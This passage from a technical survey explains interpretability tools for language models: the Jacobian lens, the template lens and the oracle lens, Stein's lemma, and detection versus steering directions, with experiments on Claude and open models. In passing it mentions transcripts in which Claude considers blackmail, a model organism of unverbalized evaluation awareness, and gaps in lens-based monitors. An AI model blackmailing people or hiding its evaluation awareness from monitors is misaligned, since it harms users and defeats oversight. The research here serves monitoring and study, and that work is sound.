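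Fewer prompts are often enough. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens fitted on 10 prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection covering eight open models, uses 25 prompts per lens. According to the documentation for *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, fitting a lens on 250 prompts for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, took 18.6 hours on two servers with eight H200 GPUs each, or about 300 GPU-hours. The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* describes fitting a lens on 100 prompts for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 11 hours on a laptop.

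This is a one-time cost per model. Afterwards, reading a layer takes one extra matrix multiplication.

### J-lens vectors and the J-space component

The J-lens vector for a token at layer ℓ is that token's row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Written as a column, it is

v = J_ℓᵀ u,

where u is the token's unembedding row. The transpose carries the row backward from the output to layer ℓ. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which extends the lens to Mamba models (a type of model built around recurrent states), uses the same formula. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain during the final normalization, and the exact formula then includes that gain.

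The angle between these vectors and the plain unembedding rows depends on depth. In Sonnet 4.5, they are nearly orthogonal in the first third of the model. Their average cosine rises to about 0.7 by the middle and approaches 1 in the last few layers, where J_ℓ makes little correction.

A researcher can read, add or ablate a J-lens vector like any other direction. What the data-derived directions don't offer is a complete list of words to describe an activation with. Ranking all tokens by dot product is the simplest way to use the list, but it tends to return "limit", "Limit" and "limits" as if they were three separate findings. Sparse decomposition is less redundant. It looks for a small set of J-lens vectors and positive weights whose sum comes as close as possible to the activation:

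h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0.

Gurnee and colleagues use the gradient pursuit algorithm. It picks the vector that best matches what is still unexplained, adjusts the weights, and repeats until it has k vectors. Once the vector for "limit" is in the sum, adding the vector for "Limit" would explain little more.

The sum is the **J-space component** of the activation, and the rest is the non-J-space component. This definition requires both the cap on k and the ban on negative weights. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an unrestricted combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation exactly, which would make the split meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 vectors. They chose this limit by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit by less than a random direction would.

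The J-space component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance of activations, with a median of 6–7% for the centered concept vectors that Lindsey's method produces. So a data-derived direction for a word overlaps only slightly with the model's tendency to say that word. Yet Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-space component has most of the effect on what the model reports about its own state.

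The decomposition works on directions as well as activations, so researchers can use it to inspect a data-derived direction before applying it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) decomposes its own directions this way, and also lists the tokens whose J-lens vectors have the highest and lowest dot products with each one. For the confounded honesty direction from the previous section, words about length might appear near the top of such a list.

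### The swap

Adding a vector for "ant" doesn't remove "spider", and ablating "spider" puts nothing in its place. The swap does both in one edit, by exchanging the amounts of the two concepts. Let v_s be the J-lens vector for the source concept and v_t the one for the target, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The edit is

c = V⁺h
h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and σ exchanges the two entries of c.

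Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.8, 5). The pseudoinverse gives the coordinates to exchange, which are the multiples of v_s and v_t that add up to (2, 0.8, 0), the part of h in the plane of the two vectors. Only v_t has a nonzero second entry, so the 0.8 there requires 1 unit of v_t. That also contributes 0.6 to the first entry, which leaves 1.4 units for v_s. The dot products of h with v_s and v_t are larger, at 2 and 1.84, because the vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and each dot product partly counts the other concept.

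Exchanging them removes 0.4 of v_s and adds 0.4 of v_t:

h′ = (2, 0.8, 5) − 0.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.84, 1.12, 5).

The dot products are now 1.84 and 2, so they have changed places too. The third coordinate is still 5, because the edit can't touch anything outside the plane of the two vectors. (If these two were the only J-lens vectors, the J-space component of h would be (2, 0.8, 0), which has 16% of its squared length.)

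The example also shows when a swap is weak. A swap moves h in proportion to the difference between the two amounts, so it barely changes anything if the model hardly uses v_s to represent the source concept. Gurnee and colleagues found that in most of their failed swaps, the source vector had not been strongly active. They sometimes double the edit, which in this example gives (1.68, 1.44, 5) and leaves more of the target than there originally was of the source. When a swap from "spider" to "ant" works, Claude changes its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6.

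### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The lens can only output single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. Even a single word may appear only in part, such as "black" for "blackmail". Adding or averaging the vectors of the pieces doesn't work well. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

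Some tokens also have several meanings, and a monitor that tracks a single token may miss the same idea in another word or language. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with this by grouping related tokens into buckets and adding up the probability that the lens gives to the tokens in each bucket. Someone still has to choose the words, which takes some of the same judgment as writing contrasting texts.

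In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers have nothing to verbalize or the lens fails to read it. The lens's limitations are probably at least partly responsible. Yan and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation grows with the number of layers between the activation and the output, as one would expect if each layer adds some nonlinearity. A variant called the R-lens changes how gradients flow back through the normalization and MLP modules but leaves the model's forward computation untouched. The documentation of the public lens collection reports that the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers, which suggests that these layers contain concepts the original lens misses. Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and nobody has worked out how common this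 is.

The lens also shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. A readout of "deceive", "user" and "operator" could come from a model that plans to deceive the user on the operator's behalf, or from one that has noticed the user trying to deceive the operator. A safety team needs to distinguish these cases, and would have to use the transcript or another method to do so.

### The template lens

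Extending the Jacobian lens to words of several tokens would require sampling as well as more gradients. The probability of "photosynthesis" depends on the model first producing "phot" and then each of the remaining pieces, so those pieces would have to be sampled before computing the gradient. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens avoids this by going back to texts.

They start from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages on varied topics that stop just before w would naturally appear and never use w themselves. The model under study processes the passages, and the average activation at the last position is μ_w. The template is

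t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the passages for all words, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

The part in parentheses is the mean difference between contexts that lead up to w and contexts that lead up to other words. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, which is called whitening, reduces the weight of coordinates that vary a lot anyway. If μ_w differs from μ by (1, 2), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 16, the template is (1, 0.125). The second coordinate has the larger gap but gets the smaller value because it typically varies by 4. The template lens uses a word to define the concept, as a token-anchored direction does, but computes the vector from activations on texts chosen for that word, as a data-derived direction does.

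### Stein's lemma

It is not obvious that a mean difference should have anything to do with an average gradient. The link is a result by the statistician Charles Stein. In one dimension, let x be Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and let g be a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast. Integration by parts moves the derivative from g to the density p:

E[g′(x)] = ∫ g′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ g(x) p′(x) dx.

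For a Gaussian, p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/σ², so

E[g′(x)] = E[g(x)(x − μ)]/σ².

The left side is the average slope of g, and the right side involves no derivatives. With many dimensions the same argument gives

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that the next word is w. The average of g(x)x is P(w)μ_w, where P(w) is the overall probability of w and μ_w is the average activation before w, so E[g(x)(x − μ)] = P(w)(μ_w − μ). Apart from the constant P(w) and the small λ, the right side is the template for w. The left side is the average gradient of the probability of w, which is close to what a J-lens vector measures.

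Yan and colleagues apply the lemma to the Jacobian lens. If activations were Gaussian, the lens's average Jacobian would equal the matrix that gives the best least-squares prediction of the final residual-stream vectors from the activations.

Real activations break the lemma's assumptions in at least two ways. One is that they aren't Gaussian, and the lemma can fail badly for non-Gaussian inputs. For g(x) = x³, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3 when x is standard Gaussian. When x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the least-squares slope is 0.6.

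The other failure probably matters more for interpretation. The lemma treats the output as a function of x alone, but a model's output also depends on the activations at other positions, which are correlated with x. Suppose the output is x + 2c, where c comes from another position, x and c each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The gradient with respect to x is 1, but the least-squares slope is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, because a high x tends to come with a high c. A template can therefore give weight to a feature that tends to occur with the word, even if the model doesn't use that feature to produce it.

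The two methods also target different things. The passages for the template stop right before the word, while a J-lens vector includes effects on much later text.

### How well the template lens works

The template lens can identify multi-token words that the Jacobian lens can't. In a transcript where Claude considers blackmail, the Jacobian lens gives the fragment "black", while the template lens gives "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues also tested both on 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens but much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. They found the same pattern for swaps on 112 pairs. In one case, exchanging the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German".

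The template lens has several faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers and skips the intermediate steps, as one would expect from a method based on correlations. It is also less reliable in the final layer, where the next word made the top ten only 67% of the time when it was in the lens's vocabulary. A few words rank highly on a large share of transcripts for no apparent reason, so Gurnee and colleagues delete them from the list.

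The template lens is also limited to a vocabulary that someone must choose beforehand. Gong and colleagues rebuilt the lens on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 200 passages per word and a bank of 38,400 words and phrases. Even this bank contained only 25.7% of the concepts in their 2,400 test questions, so the lens put the right concept in its top ten for 20–24% of the questions. Most of the failures came from gaps in the bank, since adding the missing concepts raised the figure to 68–81%.

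Gong and colleagues' swaps with templates went much worse than Gurnee and colleagues' did. Only 1–10% brought the new answer into the model's top ten and pushed the old one out. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues used different questions and a different edit, which removes one direction and adds the other at a strength measured on a second prompt. They were also testing the template lens as a baseline for their own method, Concept Lens. Concept Lens takes the top fragments from a token lens, has the model complete them into phrases, and derives a vector for each phrase from the activations that follow it in a fixed prompt. It needs no word list, and 16–59% of its swaps succeeded by the same standard. Still, the low success rate with templates is a reason not to assume that they steer other models as well as they seem to steer Claude.

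Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens removes the word list in a different way. They train one model to turn any phrase into a template vector. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors together reconstruct a given activation. On the blackmail transcript, the oracle produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him". On average, the phrases explain 31% of the variance of whitened activations. Some phrases describe the situation and others just continue the text. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing an oracle lens for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 20 to 30 for a template lens, plus $1,500 to $2,000 to have another model write the passages.

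## Theory: why the best detector need not be the best steering direction

A direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly, though researchers often use the same direction for both. A detector has to separate two groups of activations, so its quality depends on how much the activations vary for unrelated reasons. Steering works by changing what the later layers compute, so its effect depends on how those layers respond when the activations shift along the direction.

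### The Fisher discriminant

Write Δμ for the mean difference and Σ for the within-group covariance, a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same group and which coordinates vary together. The Fisher discriminant is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Fisher's linear discriminant is the direction with the largest gap between the groups' average scores relative to the spread within each group. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC, and a logistic probe trained on enough data converges to the same direction.

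Suppose the mean difference is Δμ = (2, 0.5), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each group. The discriminant is then (2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2). The gap between the means is four times as large on the first coordinate, but so is the standard deviation, so both coordinates separate the groups equally well. The discriminant rescales them to count equally, and its cosine with the mean difference is only 0.47.

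For Gaussian groups, the AUROC of a direction w is Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives Φ(1) = 0.84 for the discriminant and Φ(0.75) = 0.77 for the mean difference, so a monitor should use the discriminant.

In this example, however, the mean difference is the better steering direction. Suppose the average negative activation is at (0, 0) and the average positive one is at (2, 0.5). Adding the mean difference to the negative average moves it exactly onto the positive average. Adding the discriminant, which has the same length here, moves it to (0.5, 2). That point is only a quarter of the way to the positive average on the first coordinate and three standard deviations past it on the second, where the model's activations rarely fall. It is also slightly farther from the positive average than the starting point was (a squared distance of 4.5, up from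 4.25).

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they tried to read mental states from brain recordings. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between filters, which are weights that extract a signal from data, and patterns, which describe how the data change with the signal. The pattern for a filter w is Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the data, with both groups combined.

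A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example. One brain connection carries a behavioral score minus some noise, and another carries only the noise. Adding the two recovers the score perfectly, so the best filter is (1, 1), even though the second connection is unrelated to the behavior. If the score has a variance of 1 and is independent of the noise, the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly describes how each connection relates to the behavior. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts filters to patterns in this way for magnetic recordings, because decoders often give weight to brain regions that have no relevant signal but help cancel correlated noise.

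A probe for honesty could likewise put a negative weight on answer length, if that cancels the effect of length on another coordinate. This would help a monitor, but steering along the probe's direction would also shorten the model's answers.

Sadeghi and Becker point out what the pattern of the Fisher discriminant is. The pooled covariance equals Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of positive examples. Multiplying it by the discriminant gives

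ΣₕΣ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ,

which is just a number times Δμ. In the example above, with groups of equal size, it is 1.5 × (2, 0.5). So the best filter and the mean difference are two sides of the same contrast, one suited to reading it and the other describing how the activations differ.

This is a good reason to try steering with the mean difference, but it doesn't show that the steering will work. A pattern only describes a correlation. Activations on true and false statements may differ along directions that the later layers ignore. And if the honest answers in a contrast set are also the longer ones, correcting for covariance can't separate honesty from length.

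### What the theorem about means assumes

Im and Li's theorem in favor of the mean difference assumes very little about the data, since the pairs of activations can have any joint distribution with finite averages. Its strong assumption is that the goal of steering is to minimize the average squared distance left between paired activations. Im and Li note that the best vector on average may still work badly for individual examples, especially outliers.

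Their arguments against PCA and classifiers are narrower, resting mainly on the ideal case where every pair differs by the same vector. They do not establish that a well-trained classifier must steer worse in general. On multiple-choice questions, the classifier's vector scored 8 percentage points below the mean difference for corrigibility and 44 below it for self-awareness (36% accuracy against 80%), though its shorter length may explain some of the gap.

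The bigger limitation is that squared distance weights every coordinate equally, whether it determines the answer or has no effect on later layers.

### Steering depends on the later layers

A criterion for steering should therefore include the model's response. For a small push δ, the effect on some measure of behavior is about g·δ, where g is the average gradient of that measure. The side effect, measured as KL divergence on neutral text, is about ½δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how strongly the model's predictions react to a push in each direction. The push with the largest effect for a given side effect is then

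δ ∝ F⁻¹g.

The Fisher discriminant depends on the spread of activations within groups, which does not appear in this formula. The best detector and the best steering direction may therefore coincide, but they need not. The formula also doesn't imply that the mean difference is the best steering direction. How well it steers depends on how the later layers respond to it.

At the final layer, these quantities come directly from the unembedding matrix. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product in 2024 to connect reading and writing there. Suppose the row for "queen" minus the row for "king" is (1, 0), and the row for the French "roi" minus the row for "king" is (1, 1). The dot product of the final vector with (1, 0) is the log-odds of "queen" over "king", so (1, 0) is the right direction for reading gender. Adding (1, 0) to the final vector raises those log-odds by 1, but it also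 raises the log-odds of French over English by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds for gender by 1 and leaves those for language unchanged, so (1, −1) is the right direction for writing gender, at 45 degrees to the one for reading it.

The causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product xᵀy with xᵀMy. The matrix M is chosen to make concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular under the new product. Multiplying a concept's reading direction by M then gives its writing direction. Park, Choe and Veitch estimate M as the inverse covariance of the unembedding rows across the vocabulary. If words varied independently and equally along the two concepts in the example, that covariance would be proportional to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which turns the reading direction (1, 0) into the writing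 direction (1, −1).

This is closely related to F⁻¹g. At the final layer, F is also a covariance of unembedding rows, but it weights each token by the probability the model gives it. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) builds on this kind of geometry, in which the distance between two activations depends on how different the resulting predictions are. It introduces dual steering, a way to steer with linear probes, and proves that it changes the target concept optimally while minimizing changes to other concepts. In experiments, the method also made steering more controllable and stable. The theory applies to vectors that feed directly into a softmax, so it doesn't settle how to steer at a middle layer.

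### Testing detection and steering along one family

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much all this matters in real models. Earlier comparisons had pitted a trained probe against the mean difference. They instead moved gradually from one to the other, with the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant, and as λ grows, λI swamps Σ and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, setting λ to the average variance, 2.125, gives the direction (0.84, 0.54) and an AUROC of 0.79.

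Real models need a nonzero λ anyway, because the estimated Σ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and at least 4,000 in Gemma.

They computed 14 directions per concept in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering changed the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the log-odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was". They compared all directions at the same small side effect, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats on 200 neutral sentences.

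Detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the answers only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did. The contrast was clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) but steering along it still shifted the model toward true answers.

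Most of this can be explained by a simple model in which behavior responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. Directions at the detector end of the family have cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and within the side-effect budget Sadeghi and Becker could push them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which isn't enough to compensate. The model's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, but they were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where other parts of the push evidently helped too.

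Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They counted all directions within one standard error of the best as tied. In 59 combinations, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detectors did, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference doesn't steer at all.

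It is much less clear which direction in the family is best for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially beat the mean difference by 27–56%. But the detector had been given up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction was clearly better than the mean difference at the main layer, but some were clearly better at other layers, or when the researchers rotated activations toward the direction instead of adding it.

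So the practical advice is only to check how well a probe steers before steering with it. The study covers only three models, and it measures shifts in likelihood, which may not change the answer a model gives. The truthfulness directions were also tested on the same dataset they came from. Because the family uses a formula in place of trained probes, a probe trained on few texts could behave differently.

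### Carrying directions between models

The distinction between reading and writing also affects how to move a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's on 12,800 neutral texts, and another map in the reverse direction:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b and h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b′.

A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it goes through the forward map. Adding δ in model A corresponds to adding M_AB δ in model B. A probe is a rule for scoring activations. To apply model A's rule to an activation from model B, one has to estimate the matching activation in A:

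w·h_A ≈ w·(M_BA h_B + b′) = (M_BAᵀw)·h_B + constant.

The probe therefore moves by the transpose of the reverse map. Using the wrong map can ruin a direction. When the researchers mapped probes into Gemma as if they were steering vectors, the probes' above-chance AUROC was between −10% and 17% of that of Gemma's own probes, compared with 86–91% under the correct map. Gemma's mean differences, mapped as steering vectors, steered Llama and Qwen 62–81% as strongly as those models' own mean differences, but had almost no effect when mapped as probes.

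With the correct maps, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC across the 12 combinations of model pair and concept. Mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. This suggests that models are more similar in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be steered.

The result in 11 out of 12 cases is weaker evidence for that than it sounds. Nine of the cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The cases also aren't independent, because they reuse the same three models. AUROC makes the probes look better than they are, because a probe close to the ceiling can lose much of its separation before its AUROC falls much. The probes kept 65–79% of their separation, and by that measure they did better than the mean differences in nine cases. Finally, the maps fit the concept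 texts less well than the neutral ones, so a poor map may have reduced the steering vectors' effect.

### Steering toward "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tried combining detection and steering. They gave the models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, many about obscure subjects, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question they took the model's top answer and five random samples. They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was right and at most two samples repeated the top answer, and confident if at least four did. The "unknown" direction was the average activation on questions where no answer was right minus the average on the rest.

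Steering along this direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but on confident errors by only 2 to 5 points. It also made the models abstain on 1 to 7% of the questions they had been getting right. Random directions that had the same effect on those questions raised abstention on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points. Steering rarely turned wrong answers into right ones, and did so about as often as random directions.

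A safety team would probably worry more about confident errors, which this method barely affects. The direction may also represent declining to answer more than lacking knowledge, since the models already abstained on 68–92% of the questions with no right answer.

Detectors of "unknown" worked better as steering directions than detectors of truthfulness had. The best one steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and less well only in Llama.

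The researchers also used the detector as a gate, steering only when it flagged a question. In Llama this cut the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Qwen it cut the loss from 3 points to 0.8 and kept 84% of the gain. Only Qwen met the criterion they had set beforehand, which required keeping at least 80% of the gain while at least halving the loss. A gate based only on the model's uncertainty about its first word passed in Llama and failed in the other two models, so reading activations had no consistent advantage over reading the output.

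### What averaging gradients selects

Token-anchored directions start from the model's response. A J-lens vector is approximately the average gradient of one token's score, so a small push along it raises that score more, on average, than a push of the same length in any other direction. This vector is the g used above, without the correction by F that would limit side effects.

Under the assumptions of Stein's lemma, the best detector of "about to say this word" is also the steepest direction for making the model say it, because the average gradient of the word's probability has the form of a Fisher discriminant. The template lens uses that form for this reason. This doesn't contradict Sadeghi and Becker's results, because their truthfulness labels describe whether a text is true, not what the model is about to say, and they held the side effect fixed instead of the length of the push. They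 didn't test token-anchored directions, so how those would compare at an equal side effect remains open.

The lemma also requires Gaussian activations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge a systematic bias when activations are far from Gaussian. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rejects the Gaussian argument for transformers because a few activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

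They instead analyze the averaging itself. The average Jacobian J needn't resemble the Jacobian of any particular prompt, so it is worth asking which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1, they write the strength of the averaged response as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The magnitude a is the size of the response to a push along v, averaged over contexts and later token positions. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction that remains after averaging the response over positions within each context. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of this remaining response that is left after also averaging over contexts.

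Suppose a push changes the final vector by (2, 0) at every later position in one context, and by (0, 2) at every later position in another. The magnitude is 2, and the lag coherence is 1 because the change is the same at every position within each context. The average over the two contexts is (1, 1), with length 1.41, so the context coherence is 1.41/2, or 0.71. If the change in the second context were (−2, 0), the two changes would cancel and the lens would miss the direction, however large its effect in each context.

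The lens therefore favors directions whose effects are large, persist along the text, and stay the same across contexts. It should favor a document's topic over the part of speech of the current word. Each J-lens vector is a mixture of the directions whose effects remain after averaging, weighted by how much of the effect remains and how well it matches the token's unembedding row. This suggests that a monitor using these vectors would tend to miss concepts that the model uses differently in different contexts.

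Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on sequences generated from three independent hidden states. They varied how long each state persisted, how fast it rotated through its values, and whether its meaning depended on context. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in an ideal statistical predictor and, with few exceptions, in small two-layer transformers. They didn't test the ranking in a full-sized language model.

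None of the theory's three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Suppose a model's output is three times the first coordinate of its activation and doesn't depend on the second. The average gradient points along the first axis whether the variance there is 0.01 or 100, so that direction could account for almost none of the activation variance or almost all of it. PCA, by contrast, chooses directions by variance alone, regardless of their effect on the output. The J-space component's small share of variance in Claude, at most 10%, therefore doesn't imply that the lens is failing. But the theory doesn't explain why the share is low, since it would be equally consistent with 90%.

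### Overlap and amplification

SAE features can show how many data-derived directions are also tied to words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's decoder direction through the Jacobian lens to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They used excess kurtosis to measure how sharply the scores peaked. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and large when a few values stand far above the rest.

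A feature for numeric limits scored 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the loop variable in a certain kind of code scored 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops. Gurnee and colleagues set aside features that mainly promote the next word. The other features that scored above their threshold peaked at about 15% of the full dictionary. This figure depends on the threshold and on how well the SAE divides up the model's concepts. Even so, the large majority of features have no clear counterpart in the vocabulary, and many of these track syntax and formatting.

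Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the next layer's MLP responds to each kind of direction. They fed it a vector of length 1 along the direction and divided the size of the output by the typical output size for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio was about 1 in the first third of the model, rose to roughly 10 in later layers, and dropped in the last few. It stayed near 1 throughout the model for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to.

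Some of this advantage arises because the next MLP is one of the layers whose gradients the lens averages. The comparison among SAE features is more informative, because SAEs are trained without gradients of the later layers' outputs. The gain was highest for the 1% of features with the sharpest peaks and close to 1 for the bottom half.

In the layers just after the first third of the model, the top 1% of features had an even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features are closer to the directions the model uses, because a J-lens vector has to represent a single token. If so, the best direction for a concept may sometimes be a data-derived one that the Jacobian lens helps identify. The measurement is limited, however, because an MLP is nonlinear and may respond differently when the direction arrives with the rest of an activation.

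A high gain doesn't make a direction better for steering, either. A smaller push produces the same size of response, but that response includes both wanted and unwanted effects of the MLP. If both effects grow by the same factor, the direction would have no advantage over others compared at the same level of side effects.

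## Controlled experiments that steer with both kinds of direction

We can't determine from theory which kind of direction steers better, so several groups have tried both on the same model. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the directions really do differ and partly because of how the researchers defined success and which concepts they chose.

### Splitting a concept vector in two

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested which part of a text-derived vector steers the model. They split centered concept vectors into a J-space component, here made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a vector's variance.

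For the first test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. If the model was about to answer "Soccer", for example, they swapped soccer for rugby at every token position and checked whether "Rugby" entered the model's top five candidates. They used 14 categories, chose only targets that started outside the top ten, and made every swap the same size.

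| What the swap exchanged | Target reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

A second test gave a similar result. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, injected a concept while the model read this message, and asked what it noticed. The model reported the concept nearly as often with the J-space component as with the J-lens vector. It rarely reported the concept with the remainder, even at several times the strength.

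The remainder's small effect might depend on J-space, if later layers detect the concept and write it back there. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the edits while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates, at every position and layer, at their values from an unedited run. The remainder's success rate fell to zero in the swap test and nearly to zero in the injection test.

The experiment compares the two components at equal size. A component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so scaling it to full size stretches it about fourfold, while the remainder hardly changes. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space component is far more effective per unit of length, but not how much of the original vector's effect comes from that component at its natural size.

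The test also suits J-lens vectors unusually well, since it rewards a high score for the very word that defines the vector.

### When the model never says the concept

Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a harder test because the edited concept and the answer are different words. On 50 such questions, swapping the J-lens vectors of the intermediate concept gave the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

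Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediates (here, the animals) took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", so that swapping the animals would also swap the answers. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same layers.

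They then split text-derived directions for the intermediates. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. This mean difference had a somewhat larger J-space component than the concept vectors, with 25 J-lens vectors explaining about 10–15% of its variance. They tested 90 prompts and now counted a success when the new answer became the model's top choice.

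| What the swap exchanged | New answer became the top choice |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space components of the mean differences | 61% |
| Remainders | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The remainder did much better in this test than in the naming test, even though the standard was stricter. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different vectors and prompts, but we would expect this difference if part of the J-lens advantage in naming came from scoring the word itself. The J-space component still succeeded about twice as often as the remainder, and in this test it did as well as the J-lens vectors.

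The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into J-space. However, the clamp fixed the coordinates of every token in the J-space component and of the token that names the concept, up to 26 directions in all. Some of these directions may carry information unrelated to the intermediate, so 6% could understate what the remainder does without J-space.

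The remainder still carries information. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, but a mean-difference probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed close to its baseline. Across four such properties, including verb tense and capitalization, texts that actually had the property moved these probes by three to six standard deviations. The remainder seems to track the text's actual properties, even when the J-space component follows what the user has asked the model to think about.

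### Comparing the three lenses

The same study compares J-lens vectors with directions from the logit lens and the tuned lens. For prompts with a known intermediate, the researchers ablated each lens's direction for that intermediate and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. On the multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction caused about twice as much KL divergence as ablating either of the others. Swaps along J-lens directions also produced the matching new answer substantially more often, in all three sizes of Claude.

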